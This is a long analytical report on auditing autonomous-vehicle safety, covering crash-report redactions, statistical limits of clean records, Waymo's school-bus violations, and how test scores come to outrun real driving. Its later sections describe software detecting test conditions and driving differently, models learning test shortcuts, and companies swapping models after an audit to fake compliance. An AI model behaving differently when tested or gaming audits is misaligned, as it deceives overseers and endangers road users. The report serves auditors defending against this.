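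The release did not cover driver assistance, which accounts for far more of Tesla's crashes. Lambert found those narratives still redacted in September 2026 and has been trying to identify the fatal crashes by comparing the public file with police statements and local news. The file gives the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time of day. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the investigation had identified three more fatal crashes by November. A match can show that the system was on, but not what it did.

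Tesla has kept other safety answers private. NHTSA asked the company 21 questions about the Cybercab, its new robotaxi, and *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information. NHTSA has the full reports and can use them to investigate, but independent auditors and competitors hoping to avoid the same failure don't have them.

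### What Cruise left out

A report can also mislead even if nothing is redacted. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

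California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, the department said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

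The first reports left out the part that mattered most for judging the system, the car's own decision to pull over. A human driver's mistake started the collision, and a reader of those reports could reasonably have blamed that driver for all of it. A test of whether the car detects pedestrians ahead of it would not have covered the decision either, because the pedestrian was already under the car.

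In the Cruise case, regulators learned the truth within weeks, but only because video existed and officials had reason to ask for it. NHTSA argues against independent checks, saying that they would delay the first report, which companies file while the evidence is fresh, and that it can investigate whenever something looks wrong. The case partly supports this argument but also shows its weakness, because a report that leaves out the worst part of an incident gives investigators less reason to look.

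The order can work as intended when a report raises suspicion. By late 2024, NHTSA had used the data in investigations of crashes involving six companies, according to Engadget. NHTSA says the driver assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. In 2026, it investigated Avride, one of the robotaxi operators that publish full narratives, and a recall followed.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

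The order requires a form and a short account, but an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would rather have the sensor recordings, which companies rarely share. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people at autonomous vehicle companies who work with crash and near-crash data every day.

One obstacle to sharing crash recordings was that they would reveal part of a company's method. A useful set takes a lot of work to assemble, and the selection reflects the company's models and the tools it uses to improve them. Sharing was politically difficult even between teams in the same company. The interviewees also regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something that belongs to the public.

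Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main problem is companies' lack of a reason to share data, more than the lack of a good way to do it. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and employees may not know why their managers made a decision. But the explanation fits both Tesla's argument about competitors and the recordings that companies do release, which are mostly of everyday driving.

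The competitive argument for confidentiality is much stronger for recordings than for narratives. A competitor could learn a good deal from ten seconds of sensor data and the model's outputs, but very little from a sentence saying that an SUV rolled into the back of a stopped robotaxi. A regulator could reasonably keep the recordings confidential and still require companies to disclose the narratives.

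Sandhaus and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem, including having universities hold data on the companies' behalf. Companies could also rebuild dangerous situations in a shared simulator, so that others could test against them without seeing the original company's models. For the stop-sign crash, a shared scenario would need only the junction, the traffic and the altered sign, but someone at the company would first have to notice the sticker on the sign.

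### Why attacks are even harder to find

An attack on a trained model can look exactly like an ordinary error. A recogniser may misread a stop sign because of a sticker, faded paint or low sun, and in each case the speed data shows that the car failed to stop. The incidents that Fernández Llorca and colleagues collected were ambiguous in the same way.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two more recent cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reason in both cases. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked either car, but a reader of the public file could not tell an attack from a software fault or a driver pressing the brake.

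The maker usually holds the evidence that would show whether tampering caused an incident, but it has little incentive to look. Finding an attack would mean admitting that its model can be fooled, and a search that found nothing would take time without changing anything. Police and insurers mostly want to know who was responsible, and few would think to ask how a neural network classified a sign. If someone does ask later, a sticker used to alter the sign may already be gone.

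Many hostile acts, such as the traffic cone on the bonnet and the false bookings, also fall outside the order because they do not cause a crash. The definition of a crash requires an impact with another road user or property, so whether a smashed sensor counts could depend on how the operator reads it. If a driver notices that the car is about to run a stop sign and brakes in time, the attack has worked on the model but does not lead to a report.

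A rough calculation shows how quickly these losses add up. Let $a$ be the number of attacks in a year, $p_1$ the share that cause a reportable crash, $p_2$ the share of those crashes that the maker hears about, $p_3$ the share for which the camera images survive, and $p_4$ the share of surviving images that somebody examines closely enough to spot the tampering. The expected number of recorded attacks is

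$$E = a\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

| Stage | Invented share | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack causes a reportable crash | 2% | 20 |
| The maker hears of the crash | 60% | 12 |
| The camera images survive | 50% | 6 |
| Somebody spots the tampering | 10% | 0.6 |

With these figures, a thousand attacks would leave less than one record on average. The true shares are unknown, and the number of attacks may well be close to zero. An empty record is compatible with a thousand attacks or with almost none, so it cannot support the claim that no attacks occurred.

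The calculation also suggests starting with the images rather than with crash reporting. If makers examined every surviving image for tampering, the expected number of recorded attacks would rise from 0.6 to 6, even with no additional crash reports. If they instead heard about every crash, it would rise only to 1. The order does not require makers to examine the images, and the UN cybersecurity rules, whose threat list barely covers altered signs, do not clearly require it either.

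The statement "We have no record of an attack" would be much more informative if it came with the number of crashes checked and the method used. For example, a maker could report that it had examined the camera images from 500 crashes at junctions and found no altered signs. It could also measure how reliable that search is by adding images of altered signs from its own test drives, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many they catch.

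## What a small number of incidents can prove

Even an empty record limits how often something can be happening, as long as somebody counted the miles and would have noticed an event. Suppose that a fleet has injury crashes at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per million miles, and that one crash does not make the next more or less likely. The chance that the fleet drives $m$ million miles without any is

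$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

A fleet with a high rate would need great luck to keep a clean record. By convention, statisticians stop accepting luck as an explanation when its chance falls below 5%. Setting $e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$ gives the highest rate that the record leaves open:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After three million miles without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as one per million miles. It may also be far lower, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

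### Tesla's three million miles

On 21 October 2026 Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

That is still well below the human rate. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or about 2.9 per million miles, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin, where Tesla drove about two-thirds of its miles, at 3.25 per million on the mix of streets Waymo's cars use. If either figure applies to Tesla's routes, Tesla's driverless cars have injury crashes at most about a third as often as human drivers.

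The same miles prove much less about rarer events. The table starts from Tesla's estimates of what human drivers would have done.

| Outcome, none of which Tesla recorded | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest rate left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 0.01% | 33% of the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | 73% of the human rate |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | Just over 0.5 | About 60% | Nearly six times the human rate |

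Human drivers would probably have hit no pedestrian or cyclist over this distance either, so we can learn almost nothing from that zero. The record also doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. At Waymo's injury rate in Austin, 0.52 per million miles, a fleet would have about a 20% chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury.

The result also depends on what Tesla counts. It leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor on board and miles driven by test cars with steering wheels. That leaves the status of the Dallas pothole crash, with its disputed injury, unclear. If a monitor was in the car, Tesla's rule excludes the crash. If not, the count is arguably one. The limit then comes from the chance of one event or none:

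$$e^{-\lambda m}(1 + \lambda m) = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{4.74}{m}$$

Counting a single disputed injury raises the limit from 0.96 to 1.5 per million miles, which is still about half the human rate. One such injury can therefore change the limit more than another million miles without an injury.

Splitting the miles by driving conditions quickly weakens the evidence. According to TecnoAndroid, Tesla drove 862,000 of the miles at night and 113,000 in rain. With no injuries in either group, the upper limits on the injury rate are 3.5 per million miles at night and about 27 in rain. Both are above Tesla's estimate of the human average, so the record cannot show that the cars do better than human drivers at night or in rain.

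On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. If all of those miles were driverless and free of injuries, the limit would fall to 0.3 per million miles. But Tesla gave no details, and Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include supervised driving.

### Why deaths take so many miles

In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, ran the calculation in reverse. It asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0109 per million, so

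$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{0.0109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Even a system with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing, which requires covering that distance without a death.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, agree that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They propose combining the miles driven with earlier evidence, using a statistical method designed not to give that evidence too much credit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that this could make the required distance feasible if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the system. For a learned system, though, much of that confidence would have to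 come from tests, and part of the auditor's task is to establish how much those tests can show.

Driving enough miles is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. At that pace, a fleet would cover the distance RAND calculated in about a year and a half.

Waymo's total mileage is almost exactly RAND's figure, but it does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's calculation assumes that nobody dies, and it uses a national rate that includes motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths, which it includes in the category "serious injury or worse" rather than reporting separately.

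### What Waymo's miles show about injuries

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records from the same areas.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
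| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

A few incidents can provide strong evidence when the benchmark predicts dozens. The last row rests on only about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. The 95% upper limit for three events is 7.75, which would still be about 86% below the benchmark.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is a 2025 study by its own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's current figures use the same methods and cover nearly five times the distance.

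An independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared robotaxi crashes from the federal reports with human crashes from state police databases. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles to the end of 2024.

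Averages of this kind can hide large differences between cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which cover a later period and count only injury crashes, show an 84% reduction. The IIHS result for Austin is therefore weak evidence that the cars were worse than human drivers there, but it is a reason to keep measuring.

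### Objections to the human baseline

The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo must report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

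Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. This is reasonable, but together with the correction it produces a high benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. That is close to the 4.06 that IIHS found for all police-reportable human crashes, most of which presumably injured nobody. The two studies cover different periods and mixes of cities, so the figures need not match. Still, if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 64% below the human one, and IIHS separately found 81% fewer injury crashes. An error in the benchmark could considerably change the size of Waymo's advantage, but only an enormous error would remove it.

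Another objection is that "human drivers" include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a different comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because mileage records do not show who was sober.

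David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is riskier than an equivalent one with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark matches location but not time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also drives some of its miles with nobody in the car, so there are fewer people who could be hurt. The airbag results suggest that this is not the main explanation for its lower injury rate, because airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not it has a passenger.

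Researchers can't make this comparison for most other companies. When IIHS published its study, Waymo was the only major robotaxi operator that released its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. This comparison can show that junction crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not that the fleet crashes less often.

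### Updates, new cities and rain

All these calculations treat a fleet as one driver with one crash rate, but the software changes every few weeks, and an update that makes the cars better at junctions may make them worse near roadworks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes the strict view that a test supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, which would mean restarting the count from zero after every update.

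Most engineers would find this too strict, since a new version usually shares most of its behaviour with the old one. But carrying the old miles forward requires an assumption about how much worse the new version could be. Let the old version have driven $m_{\text{old}}$ million miles and the new one $m_{\text{new}}$, both without an event, and assume that the new rate is at most $c$ times the old one. The old rate was then at least $\lambda_{\text{new}}/c$, so the chance of the whole clean record is at most

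$$e^{-\lambda_{\text{new}}\left(m_{\text{old}}/c \,+\, m_{\text{new}}\right)}$$

and the limit on the new version's rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \frac{3}{m_{\text{old}}/c + m_{\text{new}}}$$

Each old mile therefore counts as $1/c$ of a new mile. Suppose the old version drove 100 million clean miles and the new version has driven two million.

| Assumption about the update | Highest rate left open, per million miles |
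|---|---|
| It made nothing worse ($c = 1$) | 0.03 |
| It at most doubled the rate ($c = 2$) | 0.06 |
| It raised the rate at most tenfold ($c = 10$) | 0.25 |
| No assumption | 1.5 |

The limit varies fifty-fold for the same number of miles, and the mileage doesn't determine which row to use. An auditor has to get $c$ from another source, such as tests that compare the two versions in the same simulated situations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a more general method in which assessors state what they know about the relationship between the two rates without specifying it completely.

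Waymo pools the miles driven by different software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few in each group. Pooling makes sense for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but not for judging the newest release. Waymo acknowledges the difference and relies on tests and a safety case to approve each release.

The problem is more pressing for Tesla. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that version 15 of Tesla's software will have roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions and will help extend the service through the night. Tesla's 3.11 million miles will then be a record of an older model that drove mostly by day.

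The formula also applies to a new city, with $m_{\text{old}}$ as the miles driven elsewhere. Waymo's benchmarks give some idea of how large $c$ might be, since the human injury rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A learned system's rate could vary more than that, because a city may have signs or road layouts that its training data lacked. The problem is worse for weather. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about snow.

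### Why the count does not limit attacks

A long record without attacks is not reliable evidence that attacks are rare. Estimating their frequency from that record assumes that they arrive at a steady rate, but attackers decide when to act and repeat whatever works.

Suppose that people try a certain trick $\alpha$ times per million miles and that each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. Then a record without successes limits only the product of the two:

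$$\alpha q \le \frac{3}{m}$$

If nobody has tried the trick, $\alpha$ is zero and the record fits any value of $q$, including 100%. A fleet with 271 million miles and no successful attack would have an upper limit of one per 90 million miles. If somebody then put a working sticker on a stop sign that 200 of its cars pass each day, the fleet could have 200 failures by evening. Paint does not fade faster because a car has misread it, but people do copy a trick that works. (All this also assumes that someone would notice an attack, which is doubtful.)

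Past frequency can help predict some hostile acts. Insurers can forecast burglaries because many burglars act independently and their habits change slowly. The number of people who put traffic cones on cars' bonnets may be similarly predictable, at least until a popular video leads others to copy them. Incident records are least informative about attacks that nobody has yet used and that anyone could copy.

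Testers can put an upper bound on $q$ directly by carrying out the attack themselves. If 300 staged attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is at most about 1%. This bound applies only to that attack and software under similar conditions, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone else has tried the attack.

### Waymo and the school buses

Some failures happen often enough to measure within weeks. In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

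Most of the evidence came from the Austin school district, which had video of the cars and issued citations to Waymo. It reported 19 violations to NHTSA, including one in which a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that by 5 December the district had counted 20 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

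None of these violations caused a collision, so none appears in the injury comparisons, and the federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to report them. Waymo's cars could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a dangerous fault around children.

The software detected the bus but responded wrongly. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software was meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would stop, then drive on in case it was in the bus's way. The recall covered releases from 20 August until 5 November 2025. This suggests that an update introduced the fault after the fleet had driven 100 million miles, although the start of the school year may also have brought it to light.

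Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The fix was easy to test because the cars had been committing about 1.5 school bus violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, the district would expect about three violations in two weeks of school. Two weeks without one would have been as strong evidence of improvement as 275 million miles without a death.

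By 1 December the district had issued its 20th citation, for a violation within two weeks of the fix. At the old rate, three violations would be expected in that time, and there would be a 20% chance of one or none, so a single violation does not show whether the rate fell. It does show that the fault remained. The district already had reason to be sceptical. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district's earlier letter to NHTSA listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo had given an assurance that the problem was fixed.

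On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That alone does not prove that the fix failed to help, because the period after it was much longer than the period before and Waymo was driving more miles. However, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, most of them happened in the roughly four months after the fix, compared with a period of about three months between the first affected release and the fix. That would suggest that the remedy achieved little at first and that something later worked better.

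Waymo's statement, if correct, is good evidence of the later improvement. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between March and November, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. Zero violations in 20 weeks puts the upper limit on the new rate at 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. This assumes that the district kept looking for violations and citing them as before, and that the cars still met as many buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school hours. If Waymo had agreed, the violations would have stopped regardless of any change to the software.

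At least one of the later incidents may have had a different cause. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus with its stop arms still out. A change to the driving software might not prevent that, so an investigator needs the details of each case as well as the total. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that reliability statistics have the same problem. If a log records that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

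Waymo also claimed in December 2025 that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district's count isn't enough to test this, because human drivers, who are far more numerous, also pass stopped buses. A test would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus, and how often each drove past it.

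## How a driving system becomes tuned to its test

Incident records contain little information about rare failures or new software, so auditors still depend on tests, and makers know many of those tests in advance. There are at least five ways for a system's test score to improve more than its driving on the road, and most require no intent to mislead.

### Five routes to a better score

Carmakers can engineer a car for a published test. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that carmakers can build the results they expect from Euro NCAP into their development plans. The programme's emergency braking test weights results by speed, and the usual dummies follow an international standard. Engineers with a month left will sensibly spend it on the speeds that earn points and the dummies the car will meet. They do this deliberately, but they need not want to deceive anyone. Older regulations encourage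 such tuning because they describe a few test conditions and set pass criteria only for those. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements for a range of conditions and do not limit the cases an authority may try.

A maker can also train a model on data that resembles the test. Suppose a team photographs signs in one city during one summer, then divides the pictures into a training set and a test set. No test picture is used in training, but the training pictures show the same streets and weather and were taken with the same camera. The recogniser will probably score better on this test than on pictures from elsewhere, although nobody intended that. Keeping the two sets separate, as the German trial audit required, does not prevent this.

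A team that trains many versions of a driving system and keeps the one with the best test score is selecting partly for luck, even if it acts in good faith.

A model may also learn a shortcut by itself, and its developers may not know. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test but not on the road. In a hypothetical case, a maker trains a model partly on recordings of proving-ground runs. The model could learn to brake for the platforms that carry the dummies and pass the test without having learned much about people. This resembles the worry in Kriston and colleagues' workshop report about cars that react to an artificial condition.

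Finally, software may detect test conditions and make the car drive differently than it does on ordinary roads. Somebody usually has to program this, although a model could conceivably learn it if its training rewarded different behaviour on proving grounds and on roads. A car that relies on a shortcut, by contrast, follows the same rule everywhere, and the rule fails outside the test.

Companies outside the car industry have also tuned their behaviour to an auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted the adverts it found, which gave a false impression of compliance.

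| Route | Does it need intent? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering for the published test | Deliberate work, but no wish to mislead | Other speeds, and pedestrians who look different |
| Training on data like the test | No | Pictures from other places and seasons |
| Keeping the version that scores best | No | Any new sample of cases |
| A shortcut the model finds | No | The same scene without the cue |
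| Changing behaviour during a test | Usually | A test that the software cannot tell from ordinary driving |

### Picking the best of 100 versions

The effect of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose that a maker has $k = 100$ versions of a recogniser, each of which would truly pass a share $p = 0.9$ of all the cases that the test might have included. The maker scores each version on the same $n = 200$ cases. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the truth by chance, is

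$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of 100 lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth:

$$E[\text{best}] \approx p + 2.5\,\sigma \approx 0.95$$

The maker can therefore report about 95%, even though no version is better than any other. On 200 new cases, the top-scoring version should score about 90%. If an authority required 94%, a single version would have about a 3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 100 versions passed would be about 96%.

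The calculation assumes that whether one version passes a case has no bearing on whether another does. Real versions share code and training data, so they tend to fail on the same cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two versions' scores, the formula becomes

$$E[\text{best}] \approx p + 2.5\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The effect shrinks because shared luck moves every score up or down together, and choosing between versions cannot exploit it.

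Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how alike 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Successive versions of one company's driving system are probably more alike than these classifiers were.

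| How alike the versions are | Correlation | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 95% |
| As alike as the ImageNet classifiers | 0.6 | 93% |
| Same outcome on 98% of cases | 0.89 | 92% |
| Identical | 1 | 90% |

When the versions being compared are similar, choosing the best scorer introduces less bias, but the ordinary uncertainty of a small test remains. If 100 nearly identical versions are tested on 200 cases that happen to suit them, all 100 will score too high.

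In practice, some versions are better than others, so selection also does some good. Suppose the true pass rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 independent scores would then be about 96%, but the version that achieved it would have a true pass rate of about 91%. The maker would have found a slightly better recogniser and overstated its quality by nearly five points. A larger test would reduce the overstatement. With 20,000 cases, the best of 100 versions that all had a true pass rate of 90% would score only about 90.5%. A test that large is realistic with photographs but not with runs on a proving ground.

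*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where a company could test several variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a better one this way. An auditor may find nothing wrong with the winning model itself. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that choosing among similarly accurate models can go undetected even in an audit of code and data, unless the developer registered its search plan beforehand.

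### What a hidden test gives away

In the example above, the maker could tune its system to the 200 cases using only the scores, without seeing the cases themselves. Hiding a test therefore gives limited protection if a maker can submit unlimited new versions and see every result.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using random data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as a holdout, or hidden test. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, which was no longer an independent check because the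 analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

The damage depends on whether the developer uses earlier scores to design later versions. If a developer fixes all $k$ versions before seeing any score, the largest error among the scores grows slowly with $k$. If each version can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster. Leaving out constant factors, the two rates are

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \quad \text{(fixed in advance)} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \quad \text{(worst case with feedback)}$$

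Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

Test organisers can limit tuning to the test by giving less feedback. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scoring method for competitions in which teams submit predictions repeatedly. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score.

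Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a maker's best score is 88%. A version that scores 88.6% and a version that scores 70% both get the reply "88%". The maker cannot tell a slight gain from a serious loss, so it can't collect small lucky gains and combine them. Its best score can also rise by a full point no more than about 100 times, however many versions it submits. In the worst case, the error of the Ladder grows roughly as

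$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by only about a quarter. The price is that a maker who has genuinely improved a recogniser by half a point will not find out from the test.

Blum and Hardt tried their method, the Ladder, on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, because the ordinary scores were not inflated. The contest therefore showed that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it was needed. The Ladder did help in a simulated attack, where its scores stayed close to the truth while ordinary scores soon became badly inflated.

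The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A carmaker could submit related recognisers through its suppliers or subsidiaries, so an auditor would have to treat all these companies as one participant.

Dwork and colleagues propose a stricter method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the hidden test score with random noise added, and the method deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the developer gets no more results. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%.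 When the team added 20 attributes that did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

A formal guarantee requires a very large test. The formula in the proof requires about 1.4 million hidden cases to answer 100 questions to within ten points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and 10,000 hidden cases were enough in their experiments, but that is still 50 times as many as in a test with 200 runs.

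Years of heavy reuse have done less damage to well-known image tests than the worst case would suggest. Mania and colleagues describe studies in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Scores generally fell, but the classifiers that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and the researchers found little or no sign that repeated use had caused the fall. One explanation is that the models are similar to each other. Another, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers often check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces. These findings are only limited reassurance about vehicle tests, because the ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures, which makes its chance errors about 16 times smaller than those of a test with 200 cases.

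### When the company can change the model afterwards

A company may also change its model once it knows which questions the auditor asked. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation for web platforms that make yes-or-no decisions about people. The auditor checks whether the platform treats two groups equally by measuring demographic parity, which is the share of one group that gets a "yes" minus the share of the other. It ranges from −1 to 1.

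First the company declares what kind of model it uses, for example a decision tree. The auditor then submits cases and receives the model's real answers. Afterwards, the company may switch to any other model of the same kind that gives the same answers to those cases, since the auditor could ask again and notice a difference. The auditor therefore wants cases that leave the company as little room as possible to change its model. Godinot and colleagues measure that room as the largest difference in parity between two models that both fit all the answers.

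Their main theorem covers models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. If the auditor has asked about a share $s_1$ of all cases in the first group and $s_2$ in the second, the room left is

$$(1 - s_1) + (1 - s_2)$$

An answer about one case doesn't constrain the answer to any other, so the company can set every remaining case as it likes. If the auditor asks about fractions $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the two groups, the company can move the first group's share of "yes" answers by up to $1 - s_1$ and the second group's by up to $1 - s_2$. When the auditor asks about 10% of each group, these shifts can add up to 1.8 out of a possible 2. The limits depend only on the number of questions in each group, so no method of choosing the questions can do better than random sampling.

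Most real models cannot produce every pattern of answers, but many large ones can fit almost any set of answers they are trained on and still be accurate elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to these models. They conclude that no audit of the large models now in use can be more efficient than random sampling. The extension gives only a lower bound on the company's room to maneuver, so it supports this conclusion less firmly than the theorem supports the simpler case. If this conclusion holds, the company does not have to lie, because it can train a model to give the expected answers on the audit cases and use it to pursue other aims everywhere else.

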